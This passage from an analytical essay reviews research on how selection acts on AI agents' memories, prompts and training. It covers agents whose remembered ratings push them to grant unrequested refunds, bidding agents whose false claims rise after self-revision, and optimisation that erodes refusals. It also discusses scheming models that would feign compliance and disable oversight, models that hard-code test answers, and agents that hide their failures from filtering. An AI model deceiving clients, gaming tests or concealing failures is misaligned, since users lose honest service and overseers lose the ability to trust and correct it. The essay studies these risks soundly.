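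Shao and colleagues found a different problem in agents that remember how customers rated them. A customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with high ratings may start offering refunds that nobody asked for. In 40 such cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models including Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of users or the business more than 60 per cent of the time when they had these memories, and never did so without them.

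Shao and colleagues wrote those memories by hand, so the experiment shows that a biased history can change an agent's behaviour but not that an agent would accumulate one. To test that, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an older open model, checking its answers to ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

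The agent generated this memory itself, without an attacker. The timing suggests that a single retained episode caused most of the failure, whereas the letters on Arthur's lock were assembled gradually. A researcher could check by deleting that entry at round 60 and repeating the test. The unsafe answers would stop if the failure depended on that entry, and continue if later entries were now enough to cause it.

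Agents can also store tools, small programs that they write for one task and reuse in another. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks, in which the second had a security risk that the first lacked. On average, 65.5 per cent of the attempts at the second task were unsafe. In about half of the unsafe attempts, the agent reused a tool that was itself flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, which it might also have done with a new tool.

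One of their results has more to do with best-of-n than with accumulation. They ran AFlow, a program that searches for better ways of combining model calls, for 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The workflow it settled on had the model write three independent answers, then chose among them or combined them, and tended to prefer detailed answers to cautious ones. If a single answer is a refusal 36.3 per cent of the time, three independent answers are all refusals 4.8 per cent of the time. So picking from three answers would be enough to explain the drop, even though the search may have taken many steps to find this workflow.

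### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also rewrite the instructions it follows, just as the market rewrote its agents' prompts. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents compete for contracts and then revise their own strategies. Each of the 50 scenarios has a client and two bidders. In one, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000, which neither bidder can honestly promise. The junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the senior one could finish in ten days but charges at least $6,500.

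The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with their true abilities and counts the false claims. Its judgments of individual statements agreed well with those of two human experts. After a session, the bidding agent learns whether it won, reflects on what happened and rewrites its instructions.

These are the averages for six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

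| Measure | Before the rewrite | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns that contain a false claim | 48% | 63% |

Most sessions already contained deception before the agents rewrote their instructions, and the rewrite made it somewhat more common. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once and kept the new version without comparing it with alternatives. The experiment therefore measures a single step of self-modification, and doesn't show whether deception would keep increasing, level off or decrease over more steps.

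The size of that step is uncertain too. The pre-rewrite figures are identical to those from a version of the contest in which each bidder sends one message, while the rewriting procedure uses sessions of five rounds. In the one-message version, the bidders' win rates add up to far less than 100 per cent, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. When bidders could argue over several rounds, one of them always won, even without rewriting. Part of the rise in wins may therefore come from the change in format. The last row of the table is also doubtful, because the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one when each session has one message, but the reported averages are 48 and 88 per cent respectively.

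Ying and colleagues included a version in which the agent was told not to lie while it revised its strategy. Gemini still won every contest on a smaller set of ten scenarios. The researchers conclude that honesty can win but takes more rhetorical effort. However, they measure effort by the number of false claims per session, which was about 5.3 for Gemini and Kimi K2, another of the models, against about 3.7 after neutral revision. By the study's own definition, these agents made more false claims in fewer turns, so their success can't show how well honest bidders would do.

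In nine new scenarios, the strategies that Gemini and Qwen3-Max agents had developed under instructions to deceive won every contest, while Qwen's strategy from the "honest" version won 67 per cent. Ying and colleagues take this as a reason why deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once almost everybody uses it. They didn't test this, which would require running a population of deceivers with a few honest bidders over many rounds.

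The result also depends on a client who can't check anything. The client's instructions are to ask whether a bidder has explicitly promised to meet the requirements, and a false promise passes this test as well as a true one. If the client had been able to learn afterwards that the shop was a week late, and to remember the bidder's name, the same self-revision might have favoured accuracy.

### Text that many agents share

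Once agents publish what they write, any agent's output can end up in another's context. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses a simplified version of this, in which a collection of texts represents everything that is public. In each cycle, agents learn from the collection which word tends to follow each short sequence of words, write new texts accordingly, and replace part of the collection with them.

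Suppose nobody filters the new texts. In the simplest case, where agents learn only how common each word is, let μ be a word's share of the collection, α the fraction replaced each time, and M the number of newly written words. The word's share in the next generation is

(1 − α)μ + αK/M,

where K is the number of times the word happens to appear among the M new ones. On average K/M equals μ, so the process doesn't push the word up or down. But its share varies by chance, with variance α²μ(1 − μ)/M, and the word is missing from the new texts altogether with probability (1 − μ)^M. If the new texts replace the whole collection, it can't come back. The simple models that started from *Moby-Dick* lost rare words in the same way.

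Longer patterns are more easily lost. In a hypothetical case, agents write five-word sentences whose last word must match the first, with two equally common options for each, but they can see only the previous two words. They get the match right half the time, so if they publish everything, half the sentences in the next generation will break the pattern. If an editor accepts only sentences that match, the pattern survives indefinitely, but the agents never get better at producing it and the editor has to reject half of what they write.

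Riis proves that when agents publish whatever they generate, which he calls descriptive publication, the collection settles into a state where looking further ahead gives no advantage, because the texts contain no longer-range patterns to exploit. When publication rewards a quality that short-sighted writing can't achieve, which he calls normative publication, longer-range patterns persist. He measures these patterns by the KL divergence between the published texts and what a short-sighted agent would write from them. The divergence falls to zero under descriptive publication but stays positive under normative publication, where it can be at most L log₂ s bits. Here L is the number of words ahead that selection takes into account, and s is the size of the vocabulary.

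The proofs concern models based on short word sequences, and Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave exactly the same way. The proofs also show that selection preserves structure, but not that it builds new structure. In the five-word example, the editor does the same work in every generation and the agents start each sentence from the same position. New structure could build up only if publishing one text made a better one more likely next time, as can happen when later proofs cite a published proof.

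Riis also notes that when strict selection means only finished successes get published, later readers can imitate the results but not the failed attempts and corrections that led to them. A collection of polished proofs, for example, may be a poor guide to finding a proof. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study could draw on records of both failures and successes when they wrote guidance.

### Peer checking as a ratchet

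Researchers who study human culture use the word "ratchet" for a process in which a group keeps its improvements instead of losing them. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tries to create one with small language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models solve maths problems independently, and a solution advances only if all the other models approve it. The models then rank the approved solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best enter a shared memory. After every 1,024 approved solutions, the models also train on them.

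Requiring every checker to approve a solution keeps out most errors if the checkers make mistakes independently. Suppose half of all solutions are right, and each of three checkers approves 90 per cent of right solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones. All three approve 72.9 per cent of the right ones and 0.8 per cent of the wrong ones, so only about 1 per cent of what enters the memory is wrong. If the three always make the same mistakes, about 18 per cent is wrong. Zhuang used models from different families partly for this reason, and mixed groups improved faster than groups of similar models.

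Average accuracy on four sets of maths and science questions went from 41.5 per cent for the original models to 54.8 per cent. Zhuang then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without the ranking | 47.8% |
| Without training | 45.5% |
| Without peer checking | 37.8% |

Without peer checking, the models ended up worse than they started, as did Xiong and colleagues' agents when they stored every attempt. The version without training, which is the closest to a loop that accumulates only text, gained 4 points, so most of the full system's improvement depended on changing the weights. The full system's accuracy rose steadily over the rounds, which would happen if improvements accumulated, but also if each round of training only made the models more consistent.

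### Personas and social networks for agents

People also pass text between chatbots outside the laboratory. In 2025, some users came to believe that a conscious, often mystical character had appeared in their conversations. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects examples, including prompts called seeds that users posted online so that others could bring out a similar character in their own chatbots.

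This could become cumulative selection. Posted prompts vary, people copy the ones that affect them most, and a chatbot that has read one can help write the next. Selection can be cumulative even when people do the copying, since a person also chose each of Dawkins's biomorphs. It is cumulative here if later prompts inherit changes from earlier ones and work better because of them.

Similar characters in different conversations are weak evidence of inheritance, because copies of the same model share the same tendencies. Retold texts also grow alike even when they start out different. A shared accident, such as an odd misspelling or an invented name, would be better evidence. If one appears in a prompt and then in a series of later ones, it probably spread by copying, as the damaged comment did among Hintze's self-copying models. To test whether the changes between prompts had added anything,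 a researcher could give fresh copies of a model the earliest prompt, the latest prompt, or a plain request to play a mystical, conscious AI, and compare the results.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, made the copying easier because agents can read and write posts there through software. Posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or turn against humanity soon became famous. But people own the agents, write their instructions and can tell them what to post. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous activity from human involvement. The software behind many of the agents activates them at regular intervals, so irregular gaps between posts suggest that a person stepped in. None of the six widely shared episodes it examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose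 timing suggested human involvement, and the others were mixed or had too few posts to judge.

That evidence shows where the ideas came from, but not whether they evolved. An idea planted by a person could still evolve as agents repeated and altered it, while one invented by an agent could spread unchanged. Replies don't settle the question either, because an agent may respond to a post and keep nothing from it. Researchers would have to follow particular ideas through several agents and compare them with what the same agents wrote after reading randomly chosen posts, which would serve as a neutral run.

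The same question arises about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The evaluation group METR reported in August that these agents had shared a message board. Even if there were many messages, they could be from thousands of agents separately reporting what they had found. The process would be cumulative if an agent used an earlier message to get further than it otherwise could and posted what it had learned, and a later agent then built on that.

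## Training the next model on selected outputs

Developers can also train a model on selected outputs, then use the new model to produce the next outputs. Training changes the model's weights, whereas notes, posts and shared prompts change only what it reads. In a laboratory, a scorer usually selects the outputs, but in public, users often do so without meaning to train anything. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that the public dataset JourneyDB includes only the enlarged images. Anyone who trains a model on JourneyDB is therefore using images that Midjourney's users selected.

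### Repeated rounds of best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n answers for every question. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that a single answer from it resembles the winner of best-of-n, then repeats the process starting from the new model.

To see where this leads, suppose that each new model copies the distribution of winners exactly and that the scorer never changes. Let F₀(y) be the probability that a draw from the original model ranks no higher than answer y. For the winners of best-of-n, as before, this probability is

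F₁(y) = F₀(y)^n.

The new model copies the winners, so F₁ now describes its ordinary draws. Taking the best of n of those raises F₁ to the power n, which gives F₀(y)^(n²). After k rounds,

F_k(y) = F₀(y)^(n^k).

This is also the formula for drawing n^k answers from the original model and keeping the best one. *Faster WIND* (2024) proves the same result. It also shows that if each round pulls the model back towards the original, the process settles on a compromise between winning and staying close to the original.

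For the model with three possible answers, whose probabilities were 75, 20 and 5 per cent, one round of best-of-10 raised the best answer to 40.1 per cent. A second round raises it to 99.4 per cent, just as best-of-100 would. If the best answer instead starts at one in a billion, its probability rises like this:

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent single batch | Chance that one draw is the best answer |
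|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | one in a billion |
| 3 | 1,000 | one in a million |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 8 | 100 million | 9.5% |
| 9 | 1 billion | 63% |
| 10 | 10 billion | over 99.9% |

The loop meets Neander's criterion because each round changes which answers are likely in the next. But an answer with zero probability in the original model still has zero probability after ten rounds, so the loop never produces an answer that the original model couldn't. It does reduce the number of draws needed to get a rare answer, which for this one falls from about a billion with the original model to one with the final model.

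Splitting the selection into small rounds doesn't protect against a faulty scorer. Suppose again that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but outscores all the others. Ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024, so about 64 per cent of the final model's answers would be worthless. Sessa and colleagues have practical reasons for small rounds. For instance, a developer can stop after any round instead of choosing a large n in advance.

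The table also leaves out sampling error, since nobody can copy a distribution exactly from samples. If each round collects a million winners, which takes 10 million draws, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the first round's training data include the one-in-a-billion answer. If it is missing, a model that simply memorised the winners would make it even less likely, much as retraining on sampled text loses rare words. For its probability to rise, the model has to learn what makes the winners good and apply that to an answer it has never seen. The ten rounds use 100 million draws in total, far fewer than the billion that the original model would need, but this reduction depends entirely on such generalisation.

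### When users do the selecting

Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which people choose less strictly. The model produces K outputs independently, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much users like it. This is soft best-of-n with a temperature of 1. The next model trains only on the picks, and if it fits them exactly,

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × H_t(x),

where p_t(x) is the probability of output x in round t and H_t(x) is the factor by which selection changes it. H_t(x) is always below K. With four images to choose from, an image that starts at one in a billion would therefore need at least 15 rounds to become common.

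Real growth is slower. Suppose a rare kind of image scores one point above everything else. When one such image appears among four, the user picks it with probability e/(e + 3), or about 48 per cent, instead of 25 per cent by chance. The share of these images therefore grows 1.9-fold in a round, and more slowly once they are common.

If users choose from a very large number of outputs, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), which is exponential tilting with a temperature of 1/t. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same target distribution, but here nobody gives the developer scores or says which outputs they disliked.

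Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it keeps rising until all the outputs score the same. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model. Retraining removes the other outputs in stages, but one could get the same distribution by sampling from the original model and discarding everything below the top score.

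The proof assumes that tastes stay fixed, that each model fits its data exactly, and that the original model had some chance of producing a top-scoring output. Adding fresh data from a fixed source in every round changes the result. If a share s of the training data consists of users' picks and the rest comes from a reference distribution p_ref, which is also where the loop starts, then

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s) × p_ref(x) + s × p_t(x) × H_t(x).

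Since H_t(x) is below K, no output can become more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as likely as it was at the start when sK is less than 1. With four choices and picks making up 20 per cent of the data, the limit is four times, however many rounds there are. The rare image from the example can keep growing only if picks make up more than about 53 per cent of the data, because its growth factor of 1.9 multiplied by the picks' share must exceed 1. At 50 per cent, it levels off at about ten times its original share. Fresh data therefore has an effect like that of copying errors, and there is a similar error threshold.

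Later work relaxes the other assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) retrained image models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With honest selection, the models produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest score. When an attacker manipulated the selection, adding a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to undo the effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes change in response to what the model shows them. Because tastes can drift along with the model, the limit is no longer just what users liked best at the beginning.

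### Departures from exact copying

If each winner is picked from n outputs, a model that copied the winners exactly could make an answer at most n times as likely in one round. Real training doesn't have this limit, because it changes the model and not just which of its existing outputs are chosen.

Suppose features A and B each appear independently in one answer in 1,000, and the scorer counts how many of them an answer has. About 9 per cent of the winners of best-of-100 will have A, about 9 per cent will have B, and only 0.01 per cent will have both. A next model that matched the winners exactly would also show both features in 0.01 per cent of its answers. But it might learn how common each feature is without learning that they rarely occur together. It would then combine them in about 0.8 per cent of its answers, about 8,200 times the original model's rate of one in a million.

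This is recombination, which in biology happens when sexual reproduction brings together mutations from different lineages. It helps here because the features work well together. If each feature worked only without the other, the same inexact copying would produce more bad answers.

Training on easier tasks first can have a similar effect to using a scorer that recognises partial success. Suppose a hard problem takes two steps, the model gets each one right 2 per cent of the time, and the checker looks only at the final answer. Eight attempts would include a success about 0.3 per cent of the time, so there would almost never be a success to reward. If the developer first trains the model on easier problems that use one step each, and this raises both success rates to 50 per cent, eight attempts at the hard problem will include a success 90 per cent of the time. The model still has to combine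 the two skills without having practised them together.

Training can also make a model worse. An update that makes the selected answers more likely also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so the model may lose skills that nobody was testing. Real training may even make a better answer less likely relative to a worse one, which would never happen in the ideal case.

### Gradient descent as selection

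Arthur argues that the training algorithm is itself a form of cumulative selection. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. Software measures the network's error on a random batch of examples, calculates which small change to the weights would reduce that error fastest, makes the change and repeats. In symbols,

s → s − η∇L,

where s is the full set of weights, L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

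Arthur applies his three conditions to the weights, which vary randomly because the batches are random. Weights that produce large errors change quickly, while good ones barely change and so last longer. The learning rate has to be small enough that new steps don't undo earlier gains.

A network with a single weight illustrates the third condition. Suppose its error is s²/2, where s is the weight's distance from its best value. The gradient is then s, so each step with learning rate η multiplies s by 1 − η. With η at 0.1, the distance falls to 1 per cent of its original value in 44 steps. With η at 2.1, the distance grows by 10 per cent at every step, so no improvement accumulates.

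But this example works without random variation or rejected variants. The gradient gives the direction of improvement, so it resembles the inherited learning in Lo and Zhao's model more than it resembles mutation. Random batches add noise, but they don't produce the progress. Arthur reserves the term cumulative selection for random variation. Ordinary training on a fixed text is cumulative, since every step starts from the weights that the last one left, but it is selection only in a loose sense.

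Reinforcement learning fits the description better. The model produces several answers, and the scorer's judgement of them determines how the weights change.

### The dispute over checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. If all eight are wrong, the values are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

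Companies have used this method to train models that reason at length before answering, and many researchers expected it to teach the models new ways of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by comparing pass@k before and after training. They used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems that include images.

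The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version. During one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

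Two problems are enough to show how this can happen:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Repeated best-of-n with exact copying could never produce the second row, because it would make right answers to both problems more common. With groups of eight, however, every attempt at problem B fails in 85 per cent of groups, and the model learns nothing about B from those groups. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the weights. Yue and colleagues found that after training, more problems had a success rate of zero and more had a rate near 100 per cent.

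They also looked for reasoning that the base model couldn't have produced. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. For two of these problems, they used perplexity (e raised to the average negative log-probability per token) to measure how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. They were about as predictable as the base model's own most typical answers.

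That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because perplexity is an average over tokens. If two answers of 10,000 tokens have perplexities of 1.10 and 1.11, the first is about e^90 times as likely as the second. Similar perplexities show that the style and the individual steps are typical of the base model, but not how many samples it would need to produce a correct solution.

The counts of solved problems are more persuasive. Yue and colleagues didn't find a training method that avoided the pattern. Six algorithms gave similar results, each leaving the trained model's accuracy with one attempt more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly. So did making the trained model's answers more varied, but the base model still came out ahead at large k.

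Training on another model's answers had a different effect. A small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, did better than its base at every k tested. The new material came from the larger model, so the small one didn't have to discover it.

### Counting only correct reasoning

Right answers can come from bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. A model that can narrow down the possibilities would need fewer guesses. Yue and colleagues checked solutions to some of the hardest solved problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. But GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and on AIME they could judge only about six problems per model.

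Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a much larger scale. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of k answers had both the right result and correct, complete reasoning. Another language model judged each answer's reasoning several times.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, an openly published method. When only the final answer counted, the base model again caught up. When the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the stronger test, because the competition took place after the developers had collected the base model's training data. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps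 because DAPO had used only maths problems with whole-number answers.

The comparison depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Models trained this way tend to write out more of their working, so a judge that accepts only complete reasoning might reject a short but sound solution from the base model. Wrong approvals also matter at large k. If the judge approves 1 per cent of flawed solutions, a model that reaches the right answer 100 times by bad reasoning has a 63 per cent chance of getting credit. Such errors would help whichever model guesses more, so they may have made the trained model's lead look smaller than it was. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, but they acknowledge that it makes errors and that they tested few trained models.

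They also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of answers with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. With large groups, the average value that GRPO gives to correctly reasoned answers is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. With p at 20 per cent, α at 90 per cent and β at 10 per cent, correctly reasoned answers get +1.46 on average and the others get −0.36.

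The argument shows that selection favours correct reasoning on the training problems, but not that the reasoning is new. A filter that only changed the proportions of existing answers would also favour correct reasoning. Flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer always get a positive value too, so training can reinforce them. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

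The same run improved results on questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. The base model could probably already solve some of those questions occasionally, since a model with a 4 per cent chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. Correct reasoning on AIME 2024, which wasn't part of the training, became more common within the first 20 steps. This quick change looks more like strengthening an existing ability than building a new one.

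### Longer training, combined skills and the base model's limits

Wen and colleagues also discuss work that conflicts with Yue's conclusion. *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported new patterns of reasoning but some loss in pass@k. It attributed the earlier negative results to training on a single subject and stopping too early for real exploration. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported significant improvements in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. Tests found the usual pattern for mathematics but a different one for complex puzzles.

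These results rule out the strongest version of the claim, that reinforcement learning can never raise pass@k at large k. They don't show that the trained models solved problems the base models could not solve in practice. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in ten. The trained model would lead clearly at k = 1,024, where the base model would succeed 19 per cent of the time. At k = 20,000, the base model would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

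Combining skills is the most plausible way for training to go beyond what the base model can do. If a problem needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 2 per cent of the time, it will solve the problem about three times in a billion attempts. Training each step separately up to 90 per cent would let the model solve it 59 per cent of the time. The base model can already produce each step, but no realistic number of samples from it would have included the whole solution. If the base model never gets a step right, however, training has no correct attempts at that step to reward.

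A good test would therefore use problems that combine skills the model has practised only separately. Researchers would first draw perhaps 10,000 answers to each problem from the base model and keep the problems it never solved. Its success rate on each of these is very probably below 3 in 10,000. If the trained model solved many of them with correct reasoning, training would have made them practical to solve. A few examples in the prompt might do the same for the base model, so researchers should also test it with such examples. Yue and colleagues deliberately left them out.

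There is good evidence that this kind of training makes existing solutions much easier to get, and that it can make rare ones harder to get. Researchers still dispute whether it regularly builds abilities that the base model couldn't have shown with any practical amount of compute. According to Wen and colleagues, the expense of training has kept most open studies to models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the far larger models that companies now train.

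### Testing a model before the next round inherits it

Some systems also write their own training problems. In R-Zero, Agent0 and Skill Self-Play, a model proposes tasks, software keeps those of suitable difficulty, and the learner trains on them. Each round starts from the previous round's update, whether or not that update helped. *Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) shows that the updates often did not help.

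Yang and colleagues examined 96 updates from Skill Self-Play in which the training tasks had verified answers. In 60 of them, the update failed to make correct answers to other questions more likely. They also prove that picking good tasks can't, in general, ensure a good update, because two models can answer the same questions in exactly the same way before training and then change in opposite directions when they train on those questions.

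The choice of tasks was also less reliable than it looked. When the researchers generated new answers to the tasks Agent0 had selected, 52 per cent of the tasks no longer met its difficulty standard, compared with 42 per cent for R-Zero. Both systems had estimated each task's difficulty from a small number of answers, so many tasks had passed by luck.

HeirCommit, the proposed remedy, tests the updated model on fresh questions and keeps it only if it beats the current one. Otherwise, the next round starts from the current model again. Yang and colleagues applied it to 64 updates from each system, then used separate questions to find out which updates had been harmful:

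| System | Harmful, among all 64 updates | Updates that HeirCommit accepted | Harmful, among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Self-Play | 58% | 25 | 4 |
| R-Zero | 77% | 15 | 2 |
| Agent0 | 47% | 33 | 5 |

The test also rejected between 13 and 22 per cent of the useful updates. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero had earlier used a similar test, replacing its current network only when a new one beat it. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped this comparison.

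Yang and colleagues also built a larger system, EvoHeir, and ran it for ten rounds on four small open models. In each round, EvoHeir trains two versions of the current model, picks a starting point from these three models, trains it further on an archive of worked solutions, and then applies HeirCommit. On the smallest Qwen model, the average maths score rose from 25.8 to 31.8 per cent, compared with 30.0 per cent for Agent0. Without this final test, the score reached only 29.8 per cent, a bigger drop than removing any other part caused.

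The archive keeps good solutions even when the model that wrote them is rejected. A model once wrongly gave x = 0 as the solution to √(x + 9) = √x + 1. The archive held the correct solution, x = 16, from an update that HeirCommit had rejected, and after training on it the model could solve the equation without being shown the solution. Limiting the archive to solutions from the model's own line of descent lowered the final maths score by about one point, which is modest evidence that combining material from different lineages helps.

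In these ten-round runs, passing HeirCommit's test is only weak evidence that an update helped. The test uses 32 questions with four answers each, and any improvement above zero is enough to pass, so an update that made no real difference could pass by luck nearly half the time. The paper gives a formula for a stricter threshold that would keep the risk of accepting a useless or harmful update below 5 per cent. With 32 questions, an update would then have to show an improvement of 43 percentage points. Lowering the threshold to two points while keeping the same limit on risk would take about 15,000 questions.

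A further problem is that the answer key in these runs comes from the current model. The model answers each question ten times, and if at least 70 per cent of the usable answers agree, the majority answer counts as correct. When the model consistently makes the same mistake, an update scores higher for preserving the mistake than for fixing it. The final benchmarks used real answers, so the improvements are genuine, but over many rounds this test could keep a shared error from being corrected.

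The results also do not show whether ten rounds took the models beyond what their starting versions could reach. The maths score includes MATH-Beyond, a benchmark designed to study this question, but Yang and colleagues sampled only one answer per problem there. Comparing pass@k for the first and last models would show whether the rounds had added new solutions or only made existing ones more frequent.

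## Whether cumulative selection could give AI systems new aims

Passing a test of its answers, such as HeirCommit's, shows how a model behaves under test conditions but not what it is aiming at, if it has an aim at all. An aim, which needn't be conscious, is whatever leads a system to take different actions in different situations because they bring about the same result. An agent that saves a copy of its notes after every task may just have a habit. If it finds somewhere else to save them when the usual folder is locked, even though this interferes with its current task, keeping the notes begins to look like an aim.

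An AI system is scheming if it appears to comply while covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model would answer test questions helpfully because its developers might otherwise retrain or replace it, and would act on its real aim once it expected to succeed. Most of the debate about scheming concerns training, but two of the arguments also matter for what happens after training ends.

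### Which aims training is likely to produce

According to the counting argument, many different aims would lead a capable model to behave well in training. A model that aims to help people would behave well, but so would one that aims to acquire computing power or prove as many theorems as possible, if it understands that developers discard unhelpful models. Developers intend only a few of these aims, so if training picks among them more or less arbitrarily, it will probably produce a schemer.

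The argument depends on the assumption that training selects among these aims "more or less arbitrarily". Suppose 1,000 aims would lead to good behaviour in training, and developers would be happy with ten of them. If all are equally likely, the chance of an unintended aim is 99 per cent. If training is 1,000 times as likely to reach each intended aim as each of the others, the chance falls to 9 per cent. Counting the aims doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Training usually finds neural networks that do reasonably well on new examples, even though far more networks fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, so the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks never learn anything general.

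The simplicity argument is one way to assign the missing weights. Training seems to favour simple patterns, and "get more computing power" may be simpler than everything people mean by being helpful. If each extra bit needed to specify an aim halved its probability, an aim that took ten bits fewer would be 1,024 times as likely. But nobody knows how many bits an aim takes up inside a network. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already represent helpfulness well, so further training would have little to add. A schemer also has to work out on each task that compliance serves its real aim, and training may favour a model that skips this step. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses both arguments at length.

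Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model approaches the problem from the selection process itself. It considers "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside a model drives its actions, and asks which of them would take actions in training that lead to their own selection. According to a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, several quite different patterns do equally well. Suppose a coding test is faulty and a model can pass it by hard-coding the expected answers:

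| Pattern | Why it hard-codes the answers | What it may do after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It aims for reward, or for influence in deployment | Find new ways to get what it aims for as its abilities grow |
| Schemer | Reaching deployment gives it power to use for a long-term aim | Disable oversight or influence the aims of future models |
| Kludge | It has a collection of habits that scored well in training | Probably nothing very ambitious in unfamiliar situations |

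The three behave identically on the test, so selection based on it can't separate them. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that rote habits such as hard-coding are probably less dangerous than fitness-seeking, because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar conditions.

### Why selection after training is a separate question

The weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed, so selection can't change any aims they contain. It can still act on system prompts, memories, and the number of copies running with each prompt or memory. Two agents with the same weights may pursue different results if one reads a note to keep costs down regardless of what customers ask for.

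An aim can therefore exist partly in text. The goal is written in the note, and the model plans how to reach it. Such an aim would last as long as new instances kept reading the note, and longer if developers later trained a model on those instances' work.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that selection in training leaves out much of what shapes AI motivations. Its author compares them with human motivations, which owe much to culture as well as to the conditions in which humans evolved, and expects AI motivations to change during deployment as agents get better at communicating and remembering. The author adds that an AI system's own reflection might be the main cause of its motivations. None of this depends on whether the counting argument is right. Even if training reliably produced well-meaning models, text could in principle still lead them to adopt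 other aims.

### What filtering does to a population of agents

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents with the same weights but different notes. One in 1,000 has notes that lead it to hide its failures. Each week, 20 per cent of the ordinary agents and 2 per cent of the concealing ones report a failure, and the company removes every agent that reports one.

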